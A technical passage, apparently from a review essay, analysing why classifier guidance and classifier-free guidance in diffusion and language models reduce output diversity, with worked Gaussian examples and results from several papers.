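A proper repeat would also need an unsteered comparison. Current models lack variety even without a discriminator, so a dialect missing from a steered model's output may have been missing before steering. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models in 13 languages and found that, in every language, a model's repeated answers to the same prompt were generally much alike. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), 71% of the word pairs in a sample of training data were distinct, compared with 53%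 in an OLMo model's text under nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least likely tokens, and 32% under greedy decoding.

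## Finding out why a mode disappeared

A mode can lose share under guidance for three reasons, which a count of the outputs can't distinguish. The target may be too sharp, so that the tilted distribution gives the mode less than its reference share and even a perfect sampler would produce the mode less often. The classifier may wrongly give the mode too little confidence. Or the sampler may draw from something other than the tilted distribution. These causes can occur together, and they need different fixes.

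| Cause | At γ = 1 | What changes the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Target too sharp | No loss | Only a different weight |
| Classifier error | Loss with an unconditional generator, none with a conditional one | A better classifier |
| Sampler error | Almost no loss | A different sampler, at the same weight and with the same classifier |

The table assumes that the generator is faithful without guidance.

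### A target that is too sharp

Suppose an image is a single number. Over all images it follows N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and within the wanted class it follows N(1, 0.25). The tilted distribution is proportional to p(x)^(1−γ) · p(x | y)^γ. Since the log-density of a Gaussian is quadratic, this product is Gaussian too, with

1 / variance = (1 − γ) · 1 + γ · 4 = 1 + 3γ

mean = 4γ / (1 + 3γ)

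At γ = 1 these formulas give the class distribution itself. At γ = 5 the mean is 1.25 and the variance is 0.0625, so the tilted distribution is centred beyond the class mean and has half the class's standard deviation. As γ grows, the mean approaches 4/3, where the classifier is most confident. That point lies beyond the class mean because other images become rarer with distance from zero.

Values below 0.5 make up 16% of the class but only 0.13% of the tilted distribution at γ = 5, even though the classifier and the arithmetic are both exact. If a legitimate group of images lay below 0.5, guidance working as designed would nearly eliminate it. The same effect occurs with separate modes, as in the two-subgroup example, where each unit of γ multiplies a mode's odds by the classifier's relative confidence in it.

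### A classifier that is wrong

A classifier's low confidence in a mode is an error only if it understates the share of such images that belong to the class. One can check this by grouping real images from inside and outside the class by appearance, then comparing the classifier's average probability in each group with the share of that group that belongs to the class. The biased toxicity scores described earlier fail this kind of test.

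A high weight makes such errors matter more. Suppose the classifier in the Gaussian case behaves as if the class were centred on 1.2 instead of 1. If it guides a conditional generator at γ = 5, the target's mean is 1.45 instead of 1.25. This error of 0.2 is 0.4 standard deviations of the original class but 0.8 standard deviations of the sharpened target.

The check also has to cover noisy images, because the guiding classifier works on them at every step. A classifier can be accurate on finished photographs and still misjudge a mode at high noise, when the image's broad layout is forming. The most direct experiment is to swap the classifier and keep everything else fixed. In the coloured-digit test by Kim and colleagues, this swap reversed which colour became more common.

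### Why the sampler misses the tilted distribution

To sample from the tilted distribution, a diffusion sampler needs the score of that distribution with noise added. Guidance supplies something else. Let c(x₀) be the probability that a clean image x₀ belongs to the class. Tilting the clean images first and then adding noise gives a density at the noisy image xₜ proportional to

p(xₜ) · E[ c(x₀)^γ | xₜ ]

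where E is the average over the clean images that could lie behind xₜ. An accurate classifier that looks at xₜ returns the average of c(x₀) itself, and guidance raises that average to the power γ:

p(xₜ) · ( E[ c(x₀) | xₜ ] )^γ

The two expressions agree at γ = 1. Above 1 they generally differ, because the correct expression raises each clean image's class probability to the power γ before averaging, while guidance averages first. Suppose half the clean images that could have produced xₜ certainly belong to the class and half certainly don't. At γ = 5 the correct factor is 0.5, but guidance uses 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

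*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) summarises the problem as noising and tilting not commuting, and notes that this affects both classifier guidance and CFG. An exact correction exists but takes too much computation for routine use. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) writes it as the gradient of log E[e^r | xₜ] for a general reward r, and here r is γ log c. Estimating that average requires sampling many possible final images for each noisy image, and a few rare ones with high rewards can dominate it.

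In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) calculated exactly how far the samplers miss their target distribution in a simple case. The distribution of all images has mean 0 and variance 2, and the distribution of the class has mean 0 and variance 1. The table compares the samplers' variances at γ = 5 with the corresponding results for the Gaussian case above.

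| γ = 5, exact scores | Variance, Bradley and Nakkiran's case | Mean, case above | Variance, case above |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.33 | 1.25 | 0.0625 |
| Stochastic sampler | 0.22 | 1.33 | 0.037 |
| Deterministic sampler | 0.06 | 1.50 | 0.001 |

Both samplers' distributions narrow more than the target does, and the deterministic sampler's narrows far more. Its mean is 1.50, which is beyond 4/3, the point of greatest confidence. Tilting cannot move the mean past that point at any weight.

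The overshoot comes from the early steps. Leave aside the shrinking of the image during noising, and let v be the variance of the added noise. The guided score at γ = 5 then points towards

5(1 + v) / (4 + v)

which is close to 5 when the noise is heavy and falls to 1.25 as the noise disappears. The noised tilted distribution has its mean at 1.25 the whole time. The samples therefore set off towards a point that is much too far away and do not quite make it back.

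The stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at each step, which reduces the effect of this detour, but it also targets a sharper distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran prove that, in the limit of many small steps, stochastic CFG is a deterministic step towards the plain conditional distribution followed by a noisy correction towards a tilted one with exponent 2γ − 1, which is 9 at γ = 5.

Comparing the two kinds of sampler also gives a practical test. With exact scores and small steps, they produce the same distribution at γ = 1. If a mode's share is the same for both at γ = 1 but differs at γ = 5, at least one of them is not sampling from the target distribution at γ = 5.

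#### Loss where the tilt predicts none

In Chidambaram and colleagues' clearest example, the wanted class and the other class do not overlap. The classifier gives every member of the wanted class a probability of 1, so the tilted distribution is the true class at every γ. The deterministic sampler still crowds its outputs against the edge of the wanted class farthest from the other class. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, in one dimension and at large weights, nearly all samples land in a strip along that edge. The strip narrows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the weight, so the theorem gives little information about the exact amount of crowding at everyday settings, but their simulations show the crowding clearly.

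They also prove that any error in the estimated scores, however small on average, can send samples outside the data distribution if the guidance weight is high enough. Strongly guided trajectories move past the edge of the class before they return. The network has seen little training data in that region, and a wrong score there can keep a sample from returning. Some outputs that seem to have left a minority mode may therefore have become artefacts.

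Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive exactly what a deterministic guided sampler produces. It is the tilted distribution multiplied by

exp( −½ γ(γ − 1) ∫ g² · ‖∇ log p(y | xₛ)‖² ds )

where the integral follows the path that leads to the image and g sets the amount of noise at each time. The formula penalises an image if the classifier's gradient was steep along its path. The penalty vanishes at γ = 1 and grows roughly with the square of the weight.

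Jiang and Ma tested the formula on ten points equally spaced around a circle. All ten are equally common overall, but in the wanted class four neighbouring points are twice as common as the other six. The classifier is equally confident about those four, so the tilt keeps their shares equal. They drew 200,000 samples per setting with exact scores and compared how often the least and most frequent of the four appeared.

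| γ | Least frequent as a fraction of most frequent |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.10 |

The two points at the ends of the group lose probability, while the two in the middle gain it. The formula predicted the sampled distributions to within about 2%. Since the scores are exact and the target gives the four points equal weight, the sampler must be causing the difference. None of the four points is rare, so a mode can also lose probability because it is near outputs that the condition makes less likely.

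### Three stages of a guided trajectory

Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, study guidance when a class contains several modes. In their model, the distribution of all images is a standard Gaussian, and the class is a mixture of narrower Gaussians that share a variance σ² below 1. The sampler is deterministic and the scores are exact.

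In the early stage, the image is so noisy that the conditional prediction is close to the class mean, which weights each mode by its share, and the unconditional prediction is close to zero. Guidance therefore pushes the trajectories toward γ times the class mean. Jin and colleagues prove that early guided trajectories are, on average, closer to that point than unguided ones. The class mean lies nearer the common mode, and multiplying it by γ moves the trajectories farther into that mode's region.

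In the middle stage, the modes separate and each trajectory commits to one. When two modes are equally far from the origin, the rarer one keeps a basin, a region from which trajectories always end up on its side, and the theorem provides a basin that does not depend on γ. The proof assumes that a suitable boundary between the modes exists, which Jin and colleagues justify for late times and moderate weights. The rare mode still exists under guidance at this stage, but few trajectories are still in a position to reach it. A companion result shows that any trajectory close enough to a multiple k of the class mean stays with the common mode from then on, and the distance that counts as close enough increases with k.

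In the late stage, each trajectory moves within one mode. Jin and colleagues prove that two nearby trajectories end up closer together with guidance than without it, provided that the modes are well separated. This contraction within modes therefore happens at a different time from the loss of whole modes, though a fall in recall could result from either.

The theory predicts the direction of the shift in shares but not its size, and it doesn't isolate rarity as the cause. The model assumes a single Gaussian for all images, so a rarer mode of the class makes up a smaller part of the images around it, and the classifier is correspondingly less confident there. With shares of 20% and 80%, the tilted distribution at γ = 5 would leave the rare mode only 0.1%, so even an exact sampler would lose it.

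#### A mode that vanishes for being rare

A simpler example separates the two effects. Let 80% of the class lie at +1 and 20% at −1, and let all other images, half of the total, lie at 0. A perfect classifier gives both modes a probability of 1, so the tilted distribution keeps them at 80% and 20% for every γ. At the noisiest step, the predicted image is 0.6 with the condition and 0.3 without it. Guidance at γ = 5 aims at

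5 · 0.6 − 4 · 0.3 = 1.8

which is three times as far towards the common mode as the unguided prediction. Solving the deterministic sampler's equation numerically leaves the rare mode with about 7% of the outputs instead of 20%. With equal shares, the two predictions would both be zero at the start and neither mode would lose anything. Rarity alone can therefore cost a mode most of its share, even though the ideal tilt penalises only low confidence.

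The early pull can favour the rare mode instead of the majority. If the other images lay at +2 instead of 0, the unconditional prediction would be 1.3 and guidance would pull samples towards −2.2, on the side of the rare mode. The direction of the pull depends on where the class mean lies relative to the mean of everything else. Jin and colleagues assume that the overall mean is zero, which hides this dependence. The nines that lost their usual grey background in the experiment by Roos and colleagues may be an example of a pull against the majority.

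The same reasoning helps explain why the shares of the coloured digits change, even though the ideal tilt should preserve them. While the image is still mostly noise, an accurate classifier favours the digit's usual colour. A weight above 1 exaggerates that preference, so the colour may be fixed before the shape appears.

#### Tests on an image generator

Jin and colleagues tested the early and late stages of sampling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model, using 50 steps and total weights of 3 and 9. One schedule used a weight of 9 for the first fifth of the steps and 3 afterwards, and another did the reverse. (Their appendix describes the switch backwards, but the figures make the order clear.) They compared both schedules with a constant weight of 9.

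For a clean bathroom prompt, the constant and early-high schedules mostly gave rooms with large windows and cool colours, while the late-high schedule gave more varied layouts. For a bicycle parked on a sidewalk, the constant and early-high schedules showed almost every bicycle from the side. For a man in front of a mirror, they mostly produced a dark shirt and a tall rectangular mirror. The theory predicts differences of this kind, but Jin and colleagues judged them by eye on three prompts and did not count poses or layouts.

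To test the late stage, they started several runs from identical noise and added a small random disturbance, with a standard deviation of 0.04, after a fifth of the steps. With a constant weight of 3, the final images differed by a mean squared error of 0.0103. With a weight of 3 up to the disturbance, 1 until 60% of the steps and 5 after that, the error was 0.0025, and small features such as flying cars were nearly identical across runs. Both schedules have an average weight of 3, which is a fair control, but the second also lowers the weight in the middle, which could account for part of the difference. The published comparison shows only one prompt.

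A larger measurement fits less well with the theory that early guidance reduces variety the most. Jin and colleagues measured diversity as the average squared distance between the images' features, using 1,000 prompts with 16 images each. In runs of ten steps with an average guidance weight of 7, they moved the peak of the guidance from early to late. The diversity score was 1.22 with the peak at 20% of the steps, 1.23 at 40%, 1.20 at 60% and 1.16 at 80%. Under the theory, the earliest peak should have scored lowest, but the latest one did.

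The diversity score may be part of the problem. At a constant weight, it rose from 1.07 at γ = 3 to 1.11 at γ = 7 while the images became heavily oversaturated, and differences between damaged images also raise the score. Labelling the images by layout and counting each layout would test the early-stage prediction much better. A schedule based on one of these theories can improve images even if the theory is incomplete, so how well the schedule works is a separate question.

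### Whether the distortion survives in high dimension

Real images have thousands of dimensions, and some results from one or two dimensions do not carry over. *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026) proves that CFG reproduces the true class in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. The proof assumes a stochastic sampler with exact scores and two classes of equal size, each a single Gaussian, whose centres move farther apart as the dimension grows.

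Their argument depends on when a trajectory's class becomes settled. Before that moment, guidance pushes the trajectory towards the wanted class. Once the trajectory is clearly inside, the classifier gives that class a probability close to 1 and its gradient is nearly zero, so guidance stops acting. In high dimension this happens while much noise remains, and the rest of sampling erases the effects of the earlier push. In d dimensions, the relative overshoot is of order 1/√d. In their simulations at total weights of 2.5 and 21, samples in 200 dimensions matched the target, while samples in 5 dimensions overshot it and were visibly less spread out.

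Erasing the push restores the shape of a mode, but it doesn't undo the effect of guidance on which mode a sample ends up in. In the example with points at −1, 0 and +1, the three groups can lie along a line in a space of any dimension. Only the coordinate along that line affects the choice of mode, and stretching the line changes only the noise level at which the choice occurs, so the rare mode still gets about 7%. Pavasovic and colleagues' main setting can't show this because each class has only one mode. They also say that their theory doesn't explain why guided outputs are often better in practice, and they suspect the benefit is tied to errors in the learned scores.

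Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models*, keep one Gaussian per class but place the class centres at random and vary the number of classes, M = e^(βd), where d is the dimension. If M grows more slowly than exponentially with d, β tends to zero and the distortion vanishes, as it does with two classes. The distortion remains if β stays above zero.

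The difference comes from how much the classes overlap. When there are few classes, the wanted one is already distinct at very high noise, so guidance has no effect for almost the entire process. But exponentially many classes overlap with their neighbours until the noise falls to a moderate level. Guidance distorts the trajectory until that point, called a phase transition, and too little time remains for the trajectory to recover fully. For large β, the transition never occurs. Ventura and colleagues also analyse classes that form a continuum, where the mean shifts and the variance shrinks in every dimension.

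It is debatable which regime describes a real generator. Ventura and colleagues point out that a prompt can combine three to five of roughly 1,000 concepts, which gives up to about 10¹⁵ combinations, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 35. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they tested, represents an image by 16,384 numbers. Taking that as d makes β about 0.002, where their theory predicts little distortion. If images vary in only a few dozen independent directions, β is near 1. In their measurements on 50 prompts with 20 images each, the mean shifted and the variance fell as the weight rose. This agrees with the crowded regime, but errors in the scores could also explain it.

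| Analysis | The wanted class | The other data | Result for strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chidambaram and colleagues | One interval or Gaussian | One other class | Outputs crowd away from the other class |
| Jin and colleagues | Several Gaussian modes | One broad Gaussian overall | Rare modes lose share, then each mode contracts |
| Pavasovic and colleagues | One Gaussian | One distant class of equal size | Correct in high dimension |
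| Ventura and colleagues | One Gaussian | M other classes | Correct if M is small for the dimension, distorted if exponential |

Of these results, only Jin and colleagues' bears directly on mode loss, because only their model has a minority mode inside the wanted class. The others concern the position and width of a single mode.

Li, Wang and Qu studied the single-mode case at NeurIPS 2025 in *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance*, using Gaussian data, for which the score is a linear function of the image. Jin and colleagues summarise their finding as an amplification of features specific to the class and a suppression of generic ones. Ventura and colleagues, who use the same kind of data with a stochastic sampler, add a formula for the variance. Let ρ be the variance of the class along some direction divided by the variance of all images along it. Guidance multiplies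 the class's variance in that direction by

(1 − ρ^(2γ−1)) / ((2γ − 1)(1 − ρ))

At γ = 5 this factor is 0.15 for ρ = 0.25, 0.22 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.68 for ρ = 0.9, and it approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1. The contraction is strongest for features that vary much less within the class than across the whole dataset. If corgis' poses varied as much as those of all other animals, this model would predict little contraction in pose. The model has no separate modes, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular pose would disappear.

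### The same error in text

Token-by-token steering has the same problem. Even with a perfect prefix classifier, which gives the exact probability that a text with a given beginning will end up with the attribute, steering is exact at γ = 1, as in FUDGE, but not at higher values.

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the first is equally likely to be a or b. After a, the text continues equally often with a1, which has the attribute with probability 1, or a2, which has it with probability 0. After b, it always continues with b1, which has the attribute with probability 0.5. The tilt over whole texts at γ = 2 gives

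a1: 0.25 · 1² = 0.25

a2: 0.25 · 0² = 0

b1: 0.5 · 0.5² = 0.125

so 67% of texts begin with a and 33% with b. A prefix classifier sees only that both a and b lead to the attribute half the time. Token-by-token steering multiplies both by 0.5² and chooses each 50% of the time. After a it then always picks a1, but by then the choice between a and b is over.

The true conditional distribution is also 50% each, so in this case the error happens to preserve the reference share of b, the weaker mode. The tilt that steering is supposed to follow would reduce that share.

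The error can also run the other way. If b1 instead always has the attribute, 33% of texts in the true conditional distribution begin with a. The same is true of the tilted distribution at every γ, because every remaining text has the attribute with probability 1. But the prefix classifier gives a only 0.5 and gives b 1, so steering reduces a's share to 20% at γ = 2 and 3% at γ = 5. The finished text a1 certainly has the attribute, and it becomes rare only because its opening could also have led to a text without it.

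A dialect or topic whose typical openings also occur in toxic texts could lose share in this way even if the toxicity labels were perfect. The general rule resembles Jiang and Ma's formula for images. Write cᵢ for the prefix classifier's probability after token i. Compared with the whole-text tilt, steering multiplies a text's probability, up to a common constant, by

cᵢ₋₁^γ / E[ cᵢ^γ | first i − 1 tokens ]

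at every position i after the first. At γ above 1 this factor is never greater than 1, and it is smallest where the next token will settle much of the uncertainty about the attribute. Texts that reveal the attribute early therefore gain at the expense of those that reveal it late.

The sampled distribution can also differ from the tilted one in text generators that refine many tokens at once. In a small masked diffusion example with exact probabilities, *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds a difference at every guidance weight γ above plain conditioning. The difference is small at γ = 2 and large at γ = 16.

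### Estimating how much each cause contributes

Since the tilted distribution is proportional to p(x | y) · p(y | x)^(γ−1), one can estimate a mode's share under it without running the guided sampler. Take a held-out set of real images of the class, let c(x) be the guiding classifier's probability for each clean image, and calculate

predicted share = (sum of c(x)^(γ−1) over the mode) / (sum of c(x)^(γ−1) over all the images)

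An exact sampler would produce this share from a faithful conditional generator. For an unconditional generator, the set should include images from outside the class and the exponent should be γ.

Suppose a pose makes up 20% of the real images, 12% after this reweighting and 3% of the guided outputs. The classifier's target distribution then accounts for 8 of the 17 percentage points lost. If correcting the classifier's probabilities against human labels raises the reweighted share from 12% to 18%, 6 of those 8 points come from classifier error and 2 from sharpening. The remaining 9 points come from the sampler or from errors that the classifier makes only on noisy images. Checking the classifier's probabilities on real images with noise added, one noise level at a time, helps to separate these two causes.

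The estimate becomes unreliable at high guidance weights, because a few images with very high classifier confidence dominate the sums. A low effective sample size is a warning sign. It is calculated as (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each image's weight c(x)^(γ−1). If 5,000 images have an effective sample size of 40, the predicted share is little more reliable than one estimated from 40 images.

For text, the equivalent is to generate many complete texts without steering and weight each by the discriminator's probability for the finished text, raised to the power γ. The weighted share of a dialect or topic can then be compared with its share under token-by-token steering. Both calculations use the same generator and discriminator, so a difference larger than sampling error points to the steering procedure or to the discriminator's forecasts from unfinished text.

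## Replacing the classifier with classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) removes only one of the three causes of mode loss described above, the errors of a separate classifier. It still raises the probability of the condition to a power greater than 1, and its samplers deviate from the tilted distribution much as classifier-guided samplers do.

### What CFG removes and what it keeps

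Ho and Salimans wanted to drop the classifier partly for convenience, since it has to work on noisy images and an ordinary pretrained one can't be used. They also worried that classifier guidance might improve FID and the Inception Score by fooling the image classifier that both scores depend on, because following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack. CFG follows no classifier's gradient, yet it produced a similar trade-off between the two scores, so adversarial gradients are unlikely to be the main explanation. This agrees with the small effect that Kawar and colleagues' robust classifier had on recall.

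Switching to classifier-free guidance (CFG) does not remove the effect of labelling errors, because the conditional generator learns from the same labels. Suppose subgroup B makes up 20% of the images that truly fit a condition and subgroup A the rest, and labellers wrongly rejected half of B but none of A. A conditional generator trained on these labels produces B in only 11% of its outputs at γ = 1. With exact scores, B's share of the CFG target falls to 0.8% at γ = 5, because guidance amplifies the error that the implicit classifier learned from the labels.

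The implicit classifier may also be less accurate than the one it replaces. Ho and Salimans cite earlier work in which classifiers trained directly generally outperformed classifiers derived from a generative model by Bayes' rule, even on artificial data that the generative model described correctly. They therefore treated it as an open question whether CFG would work.

### Training with dropped conditions

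CFG training differs from ordinary conditional training by one line of code, which, with a fixed probability, replaces an image's label with an empty one. The network still learns to predict the noise added to the image. It learns its unconditional prediction from the examples with an empty label and its conditional prediction from the rest.

Ho and Salimans tried dropping the label 10%, 20% and 50% of the time on 64×64 ImageNet images. The first two rates worked about equally well, and 50% gave a worse trade-off between FID and Inception Score. They concluded that the unconditional task needs only a small part of the network's capacity.

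Dropping the condition at a low rate during training leaves the unconditional prediction weaker than the conditional one. Buzzard trained a paraphrasing model with a rate of 10%, and without a condition it produced questions such as "how is oldest websites of service 2016?" The difference between the two predictions, which CFG amplifies, therefore reflects both the information in the condition and the network's lower skill at the unconditional task.

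### The original ImageNet sweep

Ho and Salimans varied the guidance weight on 128×128 ImageNet images and scored 50,000 samples at each setting. These are some of their results with 256 sampling steps, where γ = 1 + w.

| w | γ | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 2 | 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
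| 4 | 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

FID is best at γ = 1.3, and at γ = 2 it is slightly worse than without guidance. The Inception Score, which does not measure variety within a class, keeps rising as γ increases. At 64×64, where the unguided model is already good, the best γ is only 1.1.

CFG's best FID beat the 2.97 of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model, but CFG runs the large network twice per step. With 128 steps, which Ho and Salimans consider the fair comparison for speed, its best FID was 3.02. They present CFG as a way to get a similar trade-off without a classifier, and don't claim that it preserves diversity. They warn that lower diversity could do harm in applications where some parts of the data are underrepresented.

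The sweep has no recall measurements, so its evidence for lost variety is indirect. Part of the rise in FID could come from damage to individual images, since strongly guided samples had oversaturated colours. Ho and Salimans saw less variety in random samples from a single class, malamute, but they judged this by eye.

### Recall with and without CFG

Later ImageNet results include precision and recall. Tang, Bao and colleagues (2025) list scores for a range of generators at 256×256 in *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance*. The table shows seven diffusion models from their list.

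| Generator | Precision without CFG | Precision with CFG | Recall without CFG | Recall with CFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| U-ViT-H | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| MDTv2 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| VDM++ | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| L-DiT | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The models that gain the most precision from guidance also lose the most recall. The first four gain at least 0.13 in precision and lose between 0.06 and 0.14 in recall. The last three gain at most 0.07 and lose almost nothing, probably because they needed less help from guidance. In an eighth diffusion model, REPA, recall instead rises from 0.56 to 0.65, but the unguided figure of 0.56 is so far below the others that it may be a misprint.

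CFG may still give a better trade-off than an ordinary classifier. U-ViT-H and Dhariwal and Nichol's conditional model start from the same precision and recall, and both reach a precision of 0.82, but recall is then 0.57 for U-ViT-H and 0.52 for their model. The difference is larger at higher precision, where LDM has a recall of 0.48 at a precision of 0.87, compared with 0.32 at 0.88 for the classifier. The networks also differ, so CFG may not account for all of the improvement. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview, credits CFG with much higher quality in practice but describes both methods as reducing diversity.

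Tang and colleagues propose training the network to produce the guided prediction directly. They add w times the difference between the network's conditional and unconditional predictions to the noise it has to predict. Sampling then takes one run of the network per step instead of two. With this method, DiT-XL/2 reached a precision of 0.81 with a recall of 0.66, and SiT-XL/2 reached 0.81 with 0.65. Both kept nearly all of their unguided recall.

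It is hard to say why their method does better, because its target is also a sharpened one. As training proceeds, the conditional prediction inside the added term is itself already guided. Write ε_c for the trained network's conditional prediction, ε_u for its unconditional prediction and ε* for the correct conditional prediction. Training settles where

ε_c = ε* + w · (ε_c − ε_u)

and solving for ε_c gives

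ε_c = ε_u + (ε* − ε_u) / (1 − w)

This is the CFG formula with γ = 1/(1 − w), so w = 0.5 corresponds to γ = 2. A perfectly trained network would lose exactly as much diversity as CFG at the corresponding γ. The higher recall must come from a lower effective weight or from differences between the actual network and a perfectly trained one.

### Decision boundaries and ambiguous images

Zhao and Schwing (2026), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance from a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, compare classifier guidance and CFG on one-dimensional data with two classes, centred on −1 and +1. Without guidance, samples from an ordinary conditional model followed nearly straight paths to their class. Both methods bent the paths away from the boundary between the classes, more so at higher weights. CFG was more sensitive, causing strong distortion at a scale of 2.5, while classifier guidance caused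 only minor changes at a scale of 4. Zhao and Schwing suspect that dropping the condition during training makes CFG more sensitive.

If the same is true of real images, classifier guidance and CFG will both mostly remove members of a class that resemble another class. CFG could remove a corgi seen from behind for the same reason classifier guidance could.

Their evidence from real images is less direct. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FID was 1.85 at γ = 1 and rose to 8.0, 9.4 and 10.8 at weights of 2.25, 2.5 and 2.75. They then trained a second model to move generated images towards similar real ones, which lowered the last three scores to 5.8, 5.9 and 6.2. They take the improvement as support for their account, but moving outputs closer to real images should improve FID regardless of how guidance had affected them. The same procedure gave unsatisfactory results on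 ImageNet, where the choice of the most similar real photograph depended heavily on the distance measure.

Zhao and Schwing also question the assumption, used to derive classifier guidance, that noise affects images of every class in the same way. I find this objection unconvincing because the noising procedure never uses the label, so the assumption holds. Errors in the trained networks are a more likely reason that guided and ordinary conditional sampling differed at a guidance scale of 1.

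### Text-to-image models

Text-to-image models often run at much higher weights than the best ones in the ImageNet sweep. Li and colleagues used 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. With ImageNet class names as prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.50. Recall was between 0.56 and 0.60 when they applied guidance in only some of the sampling steps, so constant guidance must cause some of the loss of recall.

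They also measured how strongly CFG pushes samples at the first step. For each of 1,000 prompts, they drew ten samples of starting noise and measured the distance between the clean images that the model predicted with and without the prompt. Prompts with a larger distance tended to give less varied images. The rank correlation between distance and Vendi Score was −0.4, and it was the same size on Stable Diffusion 3.5. This fits the theory that an early pull sends samples towards common modes, but the comparison is between different prompts. A request for a Van Gogh painting allows fewer legitimate images than a request for a painting, and its prediction probably also lies farther from the unconditional one, so some of the correlation would exist even if guidance removed no diversity.

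The gender counts by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, are the clearest recent sweeps on text-to-image models. They show that CFG can substantially change a subgroup's share in a recent model, although the majority's share did not always increase.

### CFG in autoregressive language models

In a language model, CFG favours tokens that the prompt makes more likely. Suppose a common word has a probability of 10% with or without the prompt, while "dragon" has 5% with it and 0.5% without it. Ordinary sampling picks the common word twice as often as "dragon". At γ = 2, the weight of "dragon" grows tenfold, which makes it five times as likely as the common word. CFG can therefore shift probability from frequent continuations that would fit almost any text to rare ones that are distinctive of the prompt.

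Sanchez and colleagues tested this on models that are now several generations old. With Falcon-7B, CFG lowered the mean entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7 on a sample of 32,902 prompts. If these values are in nats, the effective number of choices per token fell by half, from about 220 to about 110.

CFG also changed which tokens were likely. The smallest sets of tokens that held 90% of the probability with and without CFG had only about half of their tokens in common. Lowering the sampling temperature would also reduce entropy, but it would keep the tokens in the same order of likelihood. Average token entropy can't show whether whole kinds of text disappeared.

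Their coding experiment is more relevant to that question. They ran CodeGen-350M, a small model that writes Python, on the 164 tasks of the HumanEval benchmark. They measured pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts passes the tests.

| γ | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 17.3% | 18.9% |
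| 1.5 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 14.6% | 17.6% |

At γ = 1.1, the model is more likely to solve a task on the first attempt but solves fewer tasks within 100 attempts. This pattern can appear when CFG removes rare correct solutions. If the model solves a task in 2% of its attempts, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100. If CFG reduces that 2% to zero on five of the 164 tasks, pass@1 drops by only 0.06 percentage points, while pass@100 drops by 2.6 points. A small improvement on easier tasks can easily offset the drop in pass@1. Sanchez and colleagues found many tasks that the model rarely solved without CFG and never solved with it.

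The γ = 1.1 row is the most useful for this argument because at γ = 2 pass@1 falls too, so the model has become worse at the tasks in general. But the drop in pass@100 between γ = 1 and γ = 1.1 is only about three tasks, and some of that drop could be chance. The model also sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which made its outputs much less varied even before CFG. Correct programs are only one kind of rare output, and pass rates don't show whether CFG reduced the number of different ways the model solved a task.

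People accept such losses because CFG makes a model follow instructions better. In a blind comparison of replies from the chatbot GPT4All with and without CFG, 75% of votes favoured the CFG version at γ = 3 for following a style instruction, such as to answer sadly. This test replaced the unconditional prediction with the prediction under the chatbot's default instruction, so the guidance pushed replies away from their usual style.

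Sanchez and colleagues also write the product of the guided token probabilities as proportional to the tilted distribution over whole texts. This omits the normalising constant at each token, which depends on the preceding text. CFG in a language model therefore has the same sampling error as steering with a prefix classifier, and can make a text rarer merely because its opening contains little information about the prompt.

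### CFG in diffusion language models

Buzzard's paraphrasing model applies diffusion to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Raising the total weight from 0.75 to 1 increased BLEU, which measures closeness to the reference, from 25.8 to 28.9. It also increased self-BLEU, which measures how alike the paraphrases are, from 44.2 to 55.4. Another version of the model chooses actual words at every step. Guidance at γ = 3 raised its BLEU only from 34.2 to 34.8 but its self-BLEU from 78.4 to 88.6, so most of the effect was a loss of variety. Buzzard gave the model the correct length of each paraphrase, which inflates BLEU but should not affect comparisons between weights much.

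In the printed examples, the five outputs for a question about a lost Gmail password all differ at γ = 1, and one uses the verb "recover". At γ = 2.5, three of the five are the same question about how to reset the password, and none uses "recover". With only five outputs, this is weak evidence that the wording disappeared. For a question about making money on YouTube, the number of distinct outputs instead rose from three at γ = 1 to four at γ = 2.5.

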